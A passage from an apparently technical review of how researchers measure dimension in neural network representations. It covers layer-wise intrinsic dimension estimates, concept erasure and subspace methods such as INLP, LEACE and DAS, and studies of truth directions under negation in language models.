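Schulte and Rügamer do not extend the result to images. They argue that an image file digitally approximates continuous light, and that we can blend smoothly between two images but not between two words. This is a decision about how to idealise the data, since image files also form a finite set.

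A finite set of points can still have a useful dimension at larger distances. A square grid of dots has dimension 0 in the strict sense, but the number of dots within distance r grows roughly as r² once r is several times the spacing. Dimension estimates for text, if they measure anything, measure this kind of growth.

### What drives the curves

To find out what affects the estimates, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They applied GRIDE to the last token's representation at six scales, from the 1st and 2nd neighbours to the 32nd and 64th. The estimates rose in all three models, mainly in the early layers.

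The distances between representations grew with depth, and in the early layers near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts. This pushes μ, the ratio of the far distance to the near one, towards 1, which raises the estimate. For example, if the 32nd neighbour is at distance 1.0 and the 64th at 1.1, the approximate rule for GRIDE, D ≈ 0.69/ln μ, gives a dimension of about 7. If both neighbours move away by another 1.0, the distances are 2.0 and 2.1, and the estimate is about 14. In later layers, far neighbours moved away slightly faster than near ones, and the estimates fell a little.

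Schulte and Rügamer considered two causes for the growing distances and rejected both:

- **Width:** points tend to be farther apart in spaces with more dimensions, but all three language models have a width of 4,096 at every layer. In convolutional networks, where the width does change, it followed a different curve from the estimates.
- **Cosine similarity:** representations of different prompts might become closer to perpendicular with depth. But their average cosine similarity hardly changed before the final layer, staying at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia.

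The length of the representations matched the distances much better, and Schulte and Rügamer think length very likely drives the distances. But growth in length alone cannot explain the estimates, because doubling the length of every representation doubles every distance and leaves the ratios between distances unchanged. In the convolutional networks, representations tended to get shorter with depth, yet the estimated dimension still rose in the early layers. The cloud of representations must therefore change in shape as well as size.

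They measured this change with the entropy of the spectrum. The entropy closely followed the estimated dimension across the layers of all three language models, rising early and falling later. They found a similar match in four convolutional networks and three vision transformers. They therefore propose that the profiles show how variance is distributed across linear directions.

Skean and colleagues found a dip in entropy using uncentred token representations within single prompts, while Schulte and Rügamer compared centred last-token representations across prompts, so the two results do not contradict each other.

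The match is strong evidence that the two measures respond to some of the same changes. But they are not interchangeable, because intrinsic dimension and effective rank moved in opposite directions in the network that Mordacq and colleagues trained. Schulte and Rügamer leave a formal explanation of the connection to future work.

### A strip that becomes a square

An estimate can rise while the theorem still holds. For example, suppose 100 points are scattered at random in a strip 1 long and 0.001 wide. The average gap between points along the strip is about 0.01, ten times the width, so the width has almost no effect on the distances, and a nearest-neighbour estimate of the dimension is about 1.

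If a linear layer then stretches the width by a factor of 1,000, the points fill a square with sides of length 1. A point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.05 away and may lie in any direction, so the estimate becomes about 2.

The true dimension is 2 before and after the layer. The layer is Lipschitz with L = 1,000, and its inverse never increases distances, so the layer can neither raise nor lower the dimension. To detect the strip's second dimension, an estimator needs neighbours much closer than 0.001, but few of the 100 points have any that close. With 100,000 points in the strip, most nearest neighbours would be less than 0.0001 apart, and TwoNN would give about 2 for both shapes.

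The estimate from 100 points is wrong about the true dimension, but it reflects a real change. Before the layer, the variance across the strip was a millionth of the variance along it, and afterwards the two were equal. The participation ratio also rose from almost exactly 1 to 2, which fits Schulte and Rügamer's interpretation of the curves.

Collecting more data solves the problem for a strip, but in a typical layer the number of points needed is out of reach.

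Schulte and Rügamer suggest that, as a minimum test, the values from future estimators should not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This test seems too strict for small samples. To pass it, a nearest-neighbour method would have to give the strip at least as high a dimension as the square, even though distances within the strip are almost the same as those on a line.

### Dimension at a chosen scale

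A possible reply to the theorem is that real data has a dimension only at a given scale. Cheng and colleagues took roughly this view before the theorem appeared, writing that in almost every real system the dimension depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Osman and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, cite the theorem and treat estimates at different scales as different views of the same structure.

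This interpretation also fits the control experiments by Cheng and colleagues, who found the high peak only when trained models processed ordinary text. The theorem applies equally to untrained models and shuffled text, so the peak must reflect something learned, even if it isn't a rise in the true dimension.

But on the finite-scale reading, a layer has no single correct dimension. Cheng and colleagues still write that the "true ID" probably lies where the estimate levels off. With 100,000 points in the strip, though, the estimate would level off near 2 for small neighbourhoods and near 1 for large ones, and neither value is more correct than the other as the dimension at every scale.

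Comparisons also need to use the same scale. Cheng and colleagues used one scale for all layers of a given model and text collection, but the scales for ordinary and shuffled text matched in only 3 of 15 combinations of model and collection. For Llama on Wikipedia text, for example, the nearer of the two neighbours was the 64th for ordinary text and the 16th for shuffled text. Ordinary text still had the higher peak for OPT and Pythia on novels, where the scales did match, so the choice of scale probably does not explain the difference.

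A rise in the estimate also does not necessarily mean that a representation carries more independent variables. Stretching the strip added no information, and a later layer could undo the stretch. A peak in the middle of a language model could mean that attention has brought in new information from earlier tokens, or that the network has amplified differences that were already there. We cannot tell which from the estimate alone.

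Differences in length between inputs can also change an estimate. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) accept the theorem and use layer profiles to study geometry instead of true dimension. Their method compares the distances and angles between neighbours with those in simulated balls of known dimension.

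One test used 70-dimensional data in which each point was multiplied by its own random factor. The original version of the method estimated a dimension of only 22.8. Dividing the factors out raised the estimate to 71.9. Allowing for a mismatch in the average angle between neighbours, without removing the factors, gave 66.7.

Huang and colleagues then applied the method to four pretrained convolutional networks. When the method allowed for angles, its estimates rose and fell across the layers much as they did with TwoNN and MLE. Without that allowance, the peak estimates were 100 to 214 dimensions lower. The height of a peak therefore seems much less certain than its existence.

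### A dimension that varies from token to token

A layer profile gives one dimension for each layer's whole point cloud, even at a chosen scale. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether a smooth surface of constant dimension fits the token-embedding tables of four language models.

For each token, they counted how many other tokens lay within distance r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. The slope of this curve is the local dimension. On a smooth surface without edges, the slope should stay constant as long as r is small enough for the surface to look flat. A significant change in slope therefore counts against the manifold hypothesis.

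They also tested a looser hypothesis, that the tokens lie on a fibre bundle, which here means roughly a surface with some thickness. Under this hypothesis, the slope may fall once r exceeds the thickness, but it should never rise. For example, the strip's slope is 2 at distances well below 0.001 and 1 at larger ones.

| Model | Tokens tested | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle, small / large radius | Median dimension, small / large radius |
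|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at only about one token in a thousand. But a manifold has to be smooth everywhere, so one genuine exception is enough to refute the hypothesis, and passing the test at a given token does not confirm it. A rejection can also mean that the surface bends sharply near that token. The test works only below a radius set by the curvature, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting the curves for a random sample of tokens.

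They also argue that the local dimension varies too much for any of the four tables to be a single manifold. At small radii in GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens had a dimension of 20 or less and a quarter had 531 or more. Quemy's hub of short vectors probably accounts for many of the highest values, although removing it left some of the rejections.

These results also concern structure at a finite scale. An embedding table is a finite set of points, which is strictly a manifold of dimension 0.

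Robinson and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the table carry through to the output of almost any transformer. One condition is that the number of output tokens considered is more than 2wd/ℓ but no more than w, where w is the length of the context window, d is the dimension of a smooth surface containing the tokens and ℓ is the network's width. GPT-2 has a window of 1,024 tokens and a width of 768. Its small-radius dimension of 389 would require at least 1,038 output tokens, which is more than the window holds. Its large-radius dimension of 14 would require only 38, so whether the theorem covers GPT-2 depends on the scale at which we measure the dimension.

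## How is the dimension of a single concept measured?

The measures so far describe a whole set of representations. To measure the dimension of one concept, such as the gender of the person in a biography, researchers label each input and look for the directions that carry the label. "Carry" can mean that the class averages differ along those directions, that a probe can predict the label from them, that removing them prevents a probe from predicting the label, or that editing them changes the model's behaviour. Each meaning has its own test, and the four tests can give different dimensions for the same concept in the same layer.

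### Principal components of class averages

The simplest test is to average the representations in each class and run PCA on the averages. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve of character counts this way.

PCA on K class averages can find at most K − 1 dimensions. A yes–no concept has two averages, so PCA can only find one dimension, or zero if the averages coincide. With more classes, the result can be informative. For example, if the averages for the seven days of the week lie on a circle, they span two dimensions out of a possible six.

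Averages of real data contain sampling noise, so in practice the seven averages would span all six dimensions. The researcher therefore needs a cut-off, such as the fewest dimensions that explain 95 per cent of the variance, and stretching one coordinate can then change the count.

This test misses any difference between classes that does not affect their averages. In the standard example, an XOR arrangement, one class has clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the count is zero, although the classes do not overlap.

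### Removing probe directions until the probe fails

The second test is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced to hide protected attributes such as gender. The researcher trains a linear probe, removes its direction w by replacing each representation x with x − (w·x)w/(w·w), and trains a new probe on the result, repeating this until a new probe does no better than guessing. For a yes–no concept, each round removes one direction, so the number of rounds is the concept's measured dimension. A probe for several classes has a weight vector for each class, so one round can remove several directions.

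*Null It Out* explains that a single removal is often not enough because several directions can each partly capture the concept. The test detects this redundancy, but its count can be far larger than the number of directions that must be removed. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP for gender with a single projection along the difference between the class averages. The single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well and changed the rest of the space less.

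### The smallest linear erasure

The third test is to find the smallest linear edit that hides the concept from every linear probe. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved that an edit hides the concept this way if and only if it makes all the class averages equal.

One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear probe's average score for a class is its score at the class average. If the class averages coincide, every class therefore has the same average score. Probes are usually trained with a convex loss function, for which the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average score, so no linear probe can then have a lower loss than the best constant guess. This result applies to loss, not accuracy. In the XOR arrangement, a hand-drawn line can put three of the four clusters on the correct side, but ordinary training settles on a constant guess.

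A successful edit must therefore remove every difference between the class averages. With K classes, these differences span at most K − 1 dimensions, so the smallest erasure has rank at most K − 1. For a yes–no concept whose averages differ, the smallest rank is always one. The smallest rank equals the count from the first test if that test includes every nonzero component.

Of the many edits that reach this minimum, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) moves the representations least, measured by mean squared distance. It first whitens the data, rescaling it so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. It then removes the differences between class averages and undoes the whitening.

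Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE and INLP on part-of-speech tags in BERT, whose representations have 768 dimensions. There were 18 tags, and LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over twenty rounds, and even after that a probe could predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

The rank of a LEACE edit mostly reflects the number of labels, K, and is nearly always K − 1 because sample averages are noisy. Film reviews labelled positive or negative give a rank of one, while the same reviews labelled with one to five stars would give four. A rank of one for a yes–no concept is therefore not evidence that the network stores it along a single direction, because the rank could not have been higher.

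### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE gives a rank of zero for the XOR arrangement because the two classes have the same average. INLP also stops before removing anything. A non-linear classifier can still separate the classes perfectly by multiplying the two coordinates.

The example also shows that reading a concept and hiding it can require different numbers of dimensions. Reading the class takes both coordinates, but removing either one hides it, because the remaining coordinate has the same distribution in both classes.

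Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tried to hide concepts from non-linear classifiers too. They trained a projection to make the whole distribution of representations the same for every class, not just the average. A small neural network could identify gender from BERT representations of short biographies with 99.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.5 per cent for guessing. After a LEACE-based step and their own projection had reduced the 768 dimensions to 150, accuracy fell to 55.9 per cent. But accuracy at predicting occupation also fell, from 80.0 to 65.5 per cent.

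Nearly hiding gender on this test required removing more than 600 dimensions, while hiding it from linear probes requires removing one. The larger figure is an upper limit, since a better method might have achieved the same result by removing fewer. Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no single rank is best.

### Two counts for the same data

A two-dimensional example shows another problem with the INLP count. Suppose two equally common classes have averages that differ by (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5.

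The best probe direction is the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix times the difference between the class averages, which is proportional to (1, −0.5). The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, but it is correlated with the noise in the first coordinate, so subtracting half of it cancels some of that noise.

Removing the probe's direction changes the difference between the averages to

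(1, 0) − 0.8 × (1, −0.5) = (0.2, 0.4).

The class averages still differ after the first removal, so a second probe can succeed, and the INLP count is two. If each class is normally distributed, the best accuracy is about 72 per cent before the first removal and 57 per cent after it.

We can now whiten the data by replacing the second coordinate, x₂, with (x₂ − 0.5x₁)/0.87. Within each class, the new coordinates have variance 1 and no covariance, and the class averages differ by (1, −0.58). With no correlated noise left to cancel, the best probe points along this difference. Removing its direction makes the averages equal, so the count is one. Whitening did not change the information in the data, because we can calculate the old coordinates from the new ones.

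LEACE has rank one in both cases. If the overall mean is zero, it changes (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₂, x₂) in the original coordinates. It subtracts the probe's score, x₁ − 0.5x₂, along (1, 0), the direction in which the averages differ. INLP instead subtracts along the probe's direction, so part of the difference between the averages remains.

### The general argument against counting removals

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove that this problem is general in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. They criticize a common interpretation of INLP, not INLP itself. They cite a video-model study that counted how many perpendicular probes it could train before performance fell to chance. The study took a count in the tens as a sign that the model spreads a physical variable over many dimensions.

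Their simplest case has two independent random numbers, S and N, and a label that depends only on the sign of S. The representation is (S + aN, N), where a is a constant. The count is one if a = 0 and two otherwise, but in both cases one direction is enough to predict the label and a rank-one edit is enough to hide it. The result holds whether or not the probe's training penalises large weights. They also prove a version for concepts with several numerical values, in which the number of removed dimensions doubles.

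In an eight-dimensional example, two directions were enough to predict the concept. The procedure removed two directions in the original coordinates, but it removed all eight after each of 200 random coordinate changes that stretched some directions at least three times as much as others. Measuring perpendicularity with the covariance of the data, which has the same effect as whitening, gave a count of two every time.

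The next experiment used ordinary probe training on limited data. The concept was an angle, given by its sine and cosine, and each representation had four numbers. Each round trained a new probe and then removed its two directions. With 4,000 examples and a = 0, exactly one round succeeded in each of the 20 runs. With a = 1, an average of 5.75 rounds succeeded, with a limit of eight per run. Counting two directions per round would give more than 11 dimensions in a four-dimensional space. This can happen because a new probe's weights can point partly along directions that earlier rounds removed. A weaker mixture, with a = 0.25, still had exactly one successful round in every run, so a small change of coordinates need not matter in practice.

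Jin and colleagues also tested V-JEPA2, a video model, on whether a hand in an image is touching an object. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. After ten removals in the original coordinates, the score was 0.599. They then repeated the removals in stretched coordinates and mapped the results back before testing. The score was 0.666 when the largest stretch was twice the smallest, and 0.791 when it was ten times the smallest. Twenty rotations had no effect, as expected.

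Approximate whitening had the opposite effect. In a separate test with newly tuned probes, one removal in whitened coordinates lowered the score to 0.586, while it took ten removals in ordinary coordinates to reach 0.598. Jin and colleagues call the video results exploratory because they had reused the validation data many times, but the theorems do not depend on these results.

Small samples can also inflate the dimension count. In a synthetic test with 1,024 dimensions, only one coordinate carried the concept. The researchers estimated the difference between the class averages from 100 examples and removed it, but a new probe still scored 0.881. The score fell to 0.572 when they used 8,000 examples, and to 0.499 when they removed the correct coordinate. A second probe may therefore succeed only because the first step removed a slightly wrong direction.

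A network's own coordinates are arguably special, since its normalisation layers compute lengths in them. Jin and colleagues accept that researchers may study this geometry if they say so. The count then describes the network's geometry together with the probe, the penalty and the stopping rule. Researchers can also make the count independent of coordinates by carrying the same measure of length from one set of coordinates to another, but they still have to choose that measure. Whitening is one choice, but the proof does not show that it is the correct one for meaning.

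### Comparing subspaces instead of counting directions

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose four checks for any subspace that supposedly carries a concept:

- **Retention:** how accurately a probe can read the concept inside the subspace.
- **Leakage:** how accurately a probe can read the concept after the subspace is gone.
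- **Purity:** how badly a probe does at reading a second concept inside the subspace.
- **Interference:** how badly a probe does at reading the second concept after the subspace is gone.

A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. Naowarat and colleagues used separate data for finding the subspaces, training the probes and testing them. They compared five ways of finding a subspace, plus random directions as a baseline.

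The experiments covered gender and 28 professions in BERT representations of short biographies, and 39 speech sounds (phones) and 40 speakers in HuBERT, a speech model. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for three of the methods. The first number in each pair is retention and the second is leakage. "Guess" means always choosing the most common class.

| Concept | Whole space | Guess | Probe weights | Class averages | LEACE |
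|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.1 | 53.5 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 99.2 / 58.2 | 99.3 / 58.6 |
| Profession | 74.7 | 30.0 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 76.0 / 30.0 |
| Phone | 87.8 | 7.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 82.6 / 29.6 |
| Speaker | 79.9 | 2.7 | 47.3 / 63.0 | 18.1 / 54.3 | 48.9 / 54.4 |

Gender was equally readable from the probe-weight subspace and the LEACE subspace. But removing the probe-weight subspace left gender almost fully readable, while removing the LEACE subspace made most of it unreadable. High retention therefore does not identify a unique subspace, and conclusions about the shape of one such subspace may not hold for another. Even a random subspace can have fairly high retention. A probe identified the profession 53.4 per cent of the time from a random subspace of the same size as the profession subspace.

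LEACE did best overall, but its guarantee covers only the data used to fit it. On new data, a probe could still identify 29.6 per cent of phones after erasure, well above the 7.8 per cent expected from guessing.

The effect of removing one concept on predicting another also depended on the number of classes. Removing the LEACE subspace for gender raised the error in predicting profession only from 25.3 to 26.5 per cent, while removing the larger profession subspace raised the error in predicting gender from 0.9 to 15.1 per cent.

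The measured dimension of a concept can depend on which classes are in the sample, as it does for speaker identity. In their main test, Naowarat and colleagues found the subspace using one set of speakers and checked it on another, and every method did poorly. When they used the same 40 speakers for both steps, 40 dimensions were enough for LEACE to reduce leakage to chance.

They then used 1,172 other speakers to find the subspace. With 40 dimensions, retention was 60.9 per cent and leakage was 39.7 per cent. With 500 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions, retention rose to 77.4 per cent and leakage fell to 6.9 per cent. But a probe's error in identifying phones from the subspace also fell, from 89.0 to 30.2 per cent, so the larger subspace contained much of the phone information too. The subspace did not contain all the speaker information and nothing else at any size.

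### Swapping directions to change behaviour

The first three tests examine stored representations without running the rest of the network. The fourth measures how many directions someone must edit to change the model's behavior. A common method for this is distributed alignment search (DAS), from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

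DAS uses pairs of inputs with different values of the concept. For example, the base input might be about a woman and the source input about a man. The researcher runs both through the model and records their representations at one layer. For k perpendicular unit vectors, which form the columns of a matrix U, the edited representation is

x_base + UUᵀ(x_source − x_base).

This replaces the base's position along k directions with the source's and leaves the rest unchanged. The model then finishes its computation from the edited representation. The score is the share of pairs for which the model gives the output expected if only the concept had changed, such as "he" instead of "she". Gradient descent finds the directions that give the best results, while the model's weights stay fixed.

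A concept's dimension is the smallest k that gives a high enough score. In the original method, researchers had to set k by hand and try several values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns k during training, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar approach to find what determines a model's choice of pronouns.

This test can detect an XOR arrangement if the model uses it. Swapping both coordinates moves the representation to the source's cluster, and later non-linear layers can respond to the change. Swapping only one coordinate would give the right class for some pairs and the wrong class for others, so the test would count two dimensions.

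But a successful swap can also create an effect that the model does not normally produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network. In a version of its example, three units hold the values x, 0 and x, and the output is the third unit plus twice the second. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero, so the network uses only the third.

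If the base has x = 1 and the source has x = 5, their representations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output rises from 1 to 5, as if x had changed. But the edit leaves the third unit unchanged and activates the second, which is always zero on real inputs. Replacing the first two units with their source values gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

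Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and repeating the swap. In this example, that leaves only the second unit, which is zero in both inputs, so the effect disappears. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) instead compares the swap with replacing the whole representation at the same place. In one of Makelov and colleagues' tests, swapping along a single direction in one layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name in a sentence by 46.7 per cent, while replacing that layer's whole output increased it by 8 per cent. Checking the size of the edit does not help, because a swap along a few directions is never larger than a swap of the whole representation.

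Some researchers reply that such effects can still be meaningful. Even so, such effects can make a dimension count too low. A search through thousands of dimensions may find one direction that controls the output through a normally unused pathway, giving a count of one even if the model normally uses several directions.

### A readable subspace may not be the one the model uses

Suppose a network stores the same label in two coordinates, but its later layers use only the first. A probe trained on the second coordinate would predict the label perfectly, but deleting that coordinate would not change the model's behaviour. The gender results above show that BERT contains this kind of redundancy, at least as measured by probes.

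Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in V-JEPA2 when they blanked out the 50 coordinates, out of 1,024, that were most informative about touch. A probe trained beforehand lost 0.044 to 0.068 more AUROC than it did from blanking out 50 random coordinates, while a probe trained afterwards lost almost nothing extra. The later layers of a network resemble the first probe because they cannot retrain after an edit. If an edit makes them perform worse, that shows they relied on the edited directions, but not that the information was absent elsewhere.

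The layer where a concept is easiest to read may also differ from the layer where the model most depends on it. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time and measured how well the model filled in missing words. Erasure with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although previous work had found that probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but it removed hundreds of dimensions, so the loss of other information could explain the damage.

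### The random control

Removing any subspace from a network is likely to do some damage, so a causal count needs a comparison with random subspaces. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the same number of random directions and checks whether the concept's directions matter more. Belrose and colleagues made the same comparison when they erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte both before the edit and after random erasure, but 1.73 after LEACE. Another linear eraser, which removed the same number of dimensions without whitening, raised it to 3.24. The damage therefore depends on more than the number of dimensions removed, and the second method would have exaggerated the role of parts of speech.

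Testing one random subspace is not enough, because results can vary widely from one subspace to another. When *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions of a model's representations, as few as three sometimes matched the full model's performance and sometimes did far worse. A researcher who tested only one subspace, and happened to draw one that performed well, could wrongly conclude that the concept doesn't matter.

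The control should match the share of variance or squared length removed, as well as the rank, the layers and the type of edit. In a residual stream of width 5,120, ten random directions carry about 0.2 per cent of the squared length of a representation, while ten directions that the model uses heavily may carry far more. Removing the heavily used directions could therefore do more damage simply because it is a larger edit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes this limit in its own control. The researcher should also repeat the control with many random draws. Jin and colleagues used 20 ordinary random subspaces and 20 matched for variance.

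Swap tests need a stricter control than a random subspace, because gradient descent selects their directions to make the swap succeed. A fairer control runs the same search, with the same k, after shuffling the concept labels. If this search also finds directions that reliably produce the shuffled targets on new pairs, the original score is weak evidence of how many dimensions the concept uses.

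## Is truth represented by one direction or by several?

Researchers have applied most of these methods to truth. In a typical experiment, they give a language model short true and false statements and look for a truth direction, along which the model's representations of the two groups separate. Their counts range from one direction to eight, partly because they used different statements and partly because they counted different things.

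### The case for a single direction

Marks and Tegmark made the best-known case for a single direction in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They used statements that followed simple templates, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" or "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler recount in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that a linear probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics, and on kinds of statement that were not in its training data.

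Marks and Tegmark also used patching, which replaces a representation from one run of a model with the matching one from another run. The results indicated that models hold information about a statement's truth at its final token, where most later researchers have looked for it.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measured how much such a direction affects a model's answers. They trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, and added the probe's direction to one layer of Qwen2-7B-Instruct while the model answered 617 held-out questions. Pushing towards correct answers lowered the error rate from 56 to 52 per cent, and pushing the other way raised it to 61 per cent. Random directions and directions perpendicular to the probe changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The model's answers therefore depend modestly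 on this direction, and they may depend on others too.

The main evidence against a single direction came from tests on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found that a classifier trained on affirmative statements failed on the same statements with "not" inserted, and Marks and Tegmark found the same failure in linear probes. Either the probes had missed a general truth direction, or affirmative and negated statements had separate directions.

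### A direction that flips under negation

Bürger and colleagues proposed a model with two directions. They collected true and false statements on six topics, including the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and made a negated version of each. Their approximation for the representation of a statement is

representation ≈ average + truth × (g + polarity × f).

The average is taken over statements with the same topic and polarity. Truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and polarity is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is the general truth direction, and f is the flipping direction. The change from false to true is along g + f for affirmative statements and along g − f for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly g + f, which may be useless or misleading for negated ones.

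They fitted g and f by least squares to representations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, holding out one topic at a time for testing. Along g, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, where 0.5 is chance. Along f, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones, which means that false negated statements almost always scored higher than true ones. Five other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, had a similar pair of directions.

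To check for further directions, Bürger and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average and then averaged its true and false statements separately. This leaves one true–false difference per dataset, so PCA shows how many directions these differences span. With six affirmative datasets, the first component explained about 60 per cent of the variance. With the negated datasets added, two components together explained more than 60 per cent, and these nearly coincided with g and f. Statements joined by "and" or "or", and statements translated into German, produced no significant third component.

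These percentages describe only the variance that remains after averaging. In the original representations, the same two components explained about 10 per cent of the variance. Up to 40 per cent of the truth-related variance lay outside the two components, spread over many smaller ones. Some of it was specific to a topic. After the team removed g and f, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Adding "and" statements to its training data let it generalise to "and" and "or" statements on other topics, which suggests a little more shared structure. Bürger and colleagues therefore claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

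One direction is enough to classify these statements as true or false, but describing how their representations change with truth takes two. In an evenly balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements, a linear probe needs only g. The flipping direction, f, does not help it, because true affirmative statements and false negated ones lie on the same side along f. Erasing g would prevent any linear probe from detecting truth in the mixture, consistent with the rule that a yes–no concept can always be erased with rank one. But a classifier that was also given the polarity could still read truth from f, much as in the XOR arrangement.

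### How large is the flipping part?

The angle between the affirmative and negated truth directions gives the relative size of f and g. If g + f and g − f have equal length, then f and g are perpendicular, and the cosine of that angle is

(|g|² − |f|²) / (|g|² + |f|²).

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a cosine of −0.415 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This gives |f|²/|g|² = 1.415/0.585 ≈ 2.4, so the flipping part is about 1.6 times as long as the general part. When f is longer than g, a probe trained on affirmative statements should rank negated ones backwards rather than perform at chance. Vicidomini's probe did this, with an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

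The ratio changes with depth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured how much truth-related variance f and g each explained at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, f explained about 38 per cent and g about 10 per cent. At layer 12, each explained about 33 per cent, and by layer 16 g explained more than f.

If f and g are perpendicular, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths. The flipping part is then about 1.9 times as long as the general part at layer 7 and equally long at layer 12, so the cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements is about −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. A probe trained only on affirmative statements should therefore rank negated statements backwards in early layers, perform at chance on them around layer 12, and improve after that. This broadly matches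 the measurements. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but generalised well by the middle layers.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. This narrows the earlier result but doesn't contradict it, because Bürger and colleagues looked at one layer of each model. Studies of the same network at layers 7 and 20 could reach opposite conclusions about negation.

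### Probes that do not transfer between tasks

Truth directions also differ between tasks. Azizian and colleagues state the strongest version of this claim in the title of their 2025 paper, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Poulis and colleagues class that paper with work on whether a model's own outputs are correct, which is a different question from whether an input statement is true.

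Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern using answers supplied by the datasets. They trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other datasets of questions and factual claims. Across eight models, the average AUROC on these datasets was between 0.39 and 0.66. Transfer was even worse on HaluEval, whose items combine a question, a passage and an answer. The TruthfulQA probes scored 0.18 to 0.47 there, although a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. The cosine similarity between the two probe directions had an absolute value of only 0.08.

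Probes trained on two datasets can be nearly perpendicular even if truth has the same direction in both. Suppose the average representations of true and false statements differ by the same vector, (1, 0), in each dataset. Within each class both coordinates have variance 1, but their covariance is 0.95 in one dataset and −0.95 in the other. The best probe directions are then (1, −0.95) and (1, 0.95), with a cosine similarity of 0.05, because each probe uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first. If the classes are normally distributed, each probe has an AUROC of 0.99 on its own dataset and 0.64 on the other. A probe trained on both datasets would use (1, 0) and have an AUROC of 0.76 on each.

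Joint training had a similar effect in the experiments. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on three datasets and tested them on a fourth, average scores in five instruction-tuned models rose to between 0.73 and 0.91, and the score for Mistral-7B rose from 0.39 to 0.81. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. A jointly trained linear probe still uses a single direction, so these models must have a direction that is informative across several datasets, even if training on one dataset doesn't find it. Three GPT-2 models barely improved, but they were the smallest models and the only ones without instruction tuning, so either difference could be the cause.

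Correlated noise alone cannot explain the HaluEval scores, which were below 0.5. When two datasets have the same difference between their true and false averages, the best probe for one always scores above 0.5 on the other, whatever the covariances. The true–false difference must therefore change between HaluEval and TruthfulQA. The format of the items may add a component to this difference that changes sign, as negation does.

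Task difficulty also affects how early in the network truth becomes readable. Poulis and colleagues used six factual tasks about cities and three arithmetic tasks with up to three operations per equation. Truth became readable early for simple facts, and much later for arithmetic and for counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five city names.

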